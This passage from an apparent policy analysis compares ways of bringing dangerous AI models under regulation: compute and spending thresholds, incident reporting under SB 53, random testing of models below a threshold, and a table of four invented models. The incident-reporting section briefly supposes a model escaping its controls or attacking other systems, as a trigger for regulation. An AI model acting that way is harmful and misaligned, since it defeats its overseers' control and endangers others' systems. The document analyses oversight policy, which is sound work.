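Regulators could share the expensive parts of testing, such as secure computers and classified information about weapons, and have different teams write the test questions. However, those teams would draw on the same few experts.

### Incidents and random samples

Under SB 53, a developer has to report a critical incident only if the model involved is above the compute threshold. A law could instead require a report from any developer whose model escapes its controls or attacks someone else's systems, and then bring that model under the full rules. This would catch models that nobody had predicted would be dangerous, including small ones. Every regulator could use this rule without agreeing on a measure of size.

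An incident trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it is useful mainly if it includes near misses. The proposals Anthropic and OpenAI made in June 2026 did not go that far. Anthropic repeated most of the state laws' definition of an incident, which arguably did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI referred only to incidents "involving deployed models", although one of the models in the break-in was unreleased. An incident trigger also misses developers that don't monitor their models closely enough to notice an incident, and small companies are the least likely to have the staff for that monitoring.

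Random testing would address a different problem, which is that no regulator knows how many dangerous models its threshold misses. Tax authorities audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. An AI regulator could likewise pick random models below the threshold and test them for dangerous abilities. No frontier AI law now in force requires this.

Even a modest sample would be useful. If a regulator tested 60 randomly chosen models below the threshold and found none dangerous, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all models below the threshold were dangerous. If its test caught only half of the dangerous models, that limit would be about 10%. The regulator could also test a larger share of the models that have many users or training compute just below the threshold, and correct the estimate for this oversampling.

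The main cost is the testing, which countries could share. A regulator can test a model with published weights without the developer's help, but it would need legal powers to examine one that a company uses only internally. It would also need a list of models to sample from, and no such list includes every model that small developers train.

### Four hypothetical models

This example uses four invented models, all assumed to be dangerous. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research has trained a large general model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a more efficient one with 4 × 10^25. A start-up that spends $50 million a year has trained a small general model with 5 × 10^24 operations and a specialised biology model with 10^24.

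| Rule | Large general model | Efficient general model | Start-up's small general model | Start-up's biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Threshold of 10^25, with or without Anthropic's size condition | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Threshold lowered to 3 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| One tenth of the largest run, if that is 10^27 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
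| Threshold of 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models, as in Executive Order 14110 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| EU threshold with designation | Covered | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it | Missed, because it is not general-purpose |
| Spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Limit on loss in predicting code | Covered | Probably covered | Uncertain | Probably missed |
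| Mandatory test of every model for help with biological weapons | Covered if the test works | Covered if the test works | Covered if the test works | Covered if the test suits specialised models |
| Incident report from any developer | After an incident | After an incident | After an incident | After an incident |
| Threshold of 10^26 with random tests of one in ten smaller models | Covered | 10% chance of a test | 10% chance of a test | 10% chance of a test |

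The efficient general model is the easiest gap to close. Regulators could either lower the threshold to 10^25 or cover large developers based on their spending, and either rule would address most of what Anthropic disclosed. The spending rule would also have covered the small general model if the large company had trained it.

The start-up's models are harder to cover. A legislature could cover all four models automatically by combining a general threshold of 3 × 10^24 operations with the executive order's threshold for biological models. But a training run of that size costs only about $700,000 in chips, so the law would also cover many harmless models from universities and small companies. That might be acceptable if the law required only a standard test and a report of the result.

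Having different rules in different jurisdictions helps only if the rules differ on the models that are hard to catch. If California used a spending rule, South Korea a threshold of 10^25 operations, and New York a threshold of one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, all three would miss both of the start-up's models despite their differences. If one of them kept 10^26 and added random tests or a threshold for biological models, its regulators would have some chance of finding a danger that the others had missed.
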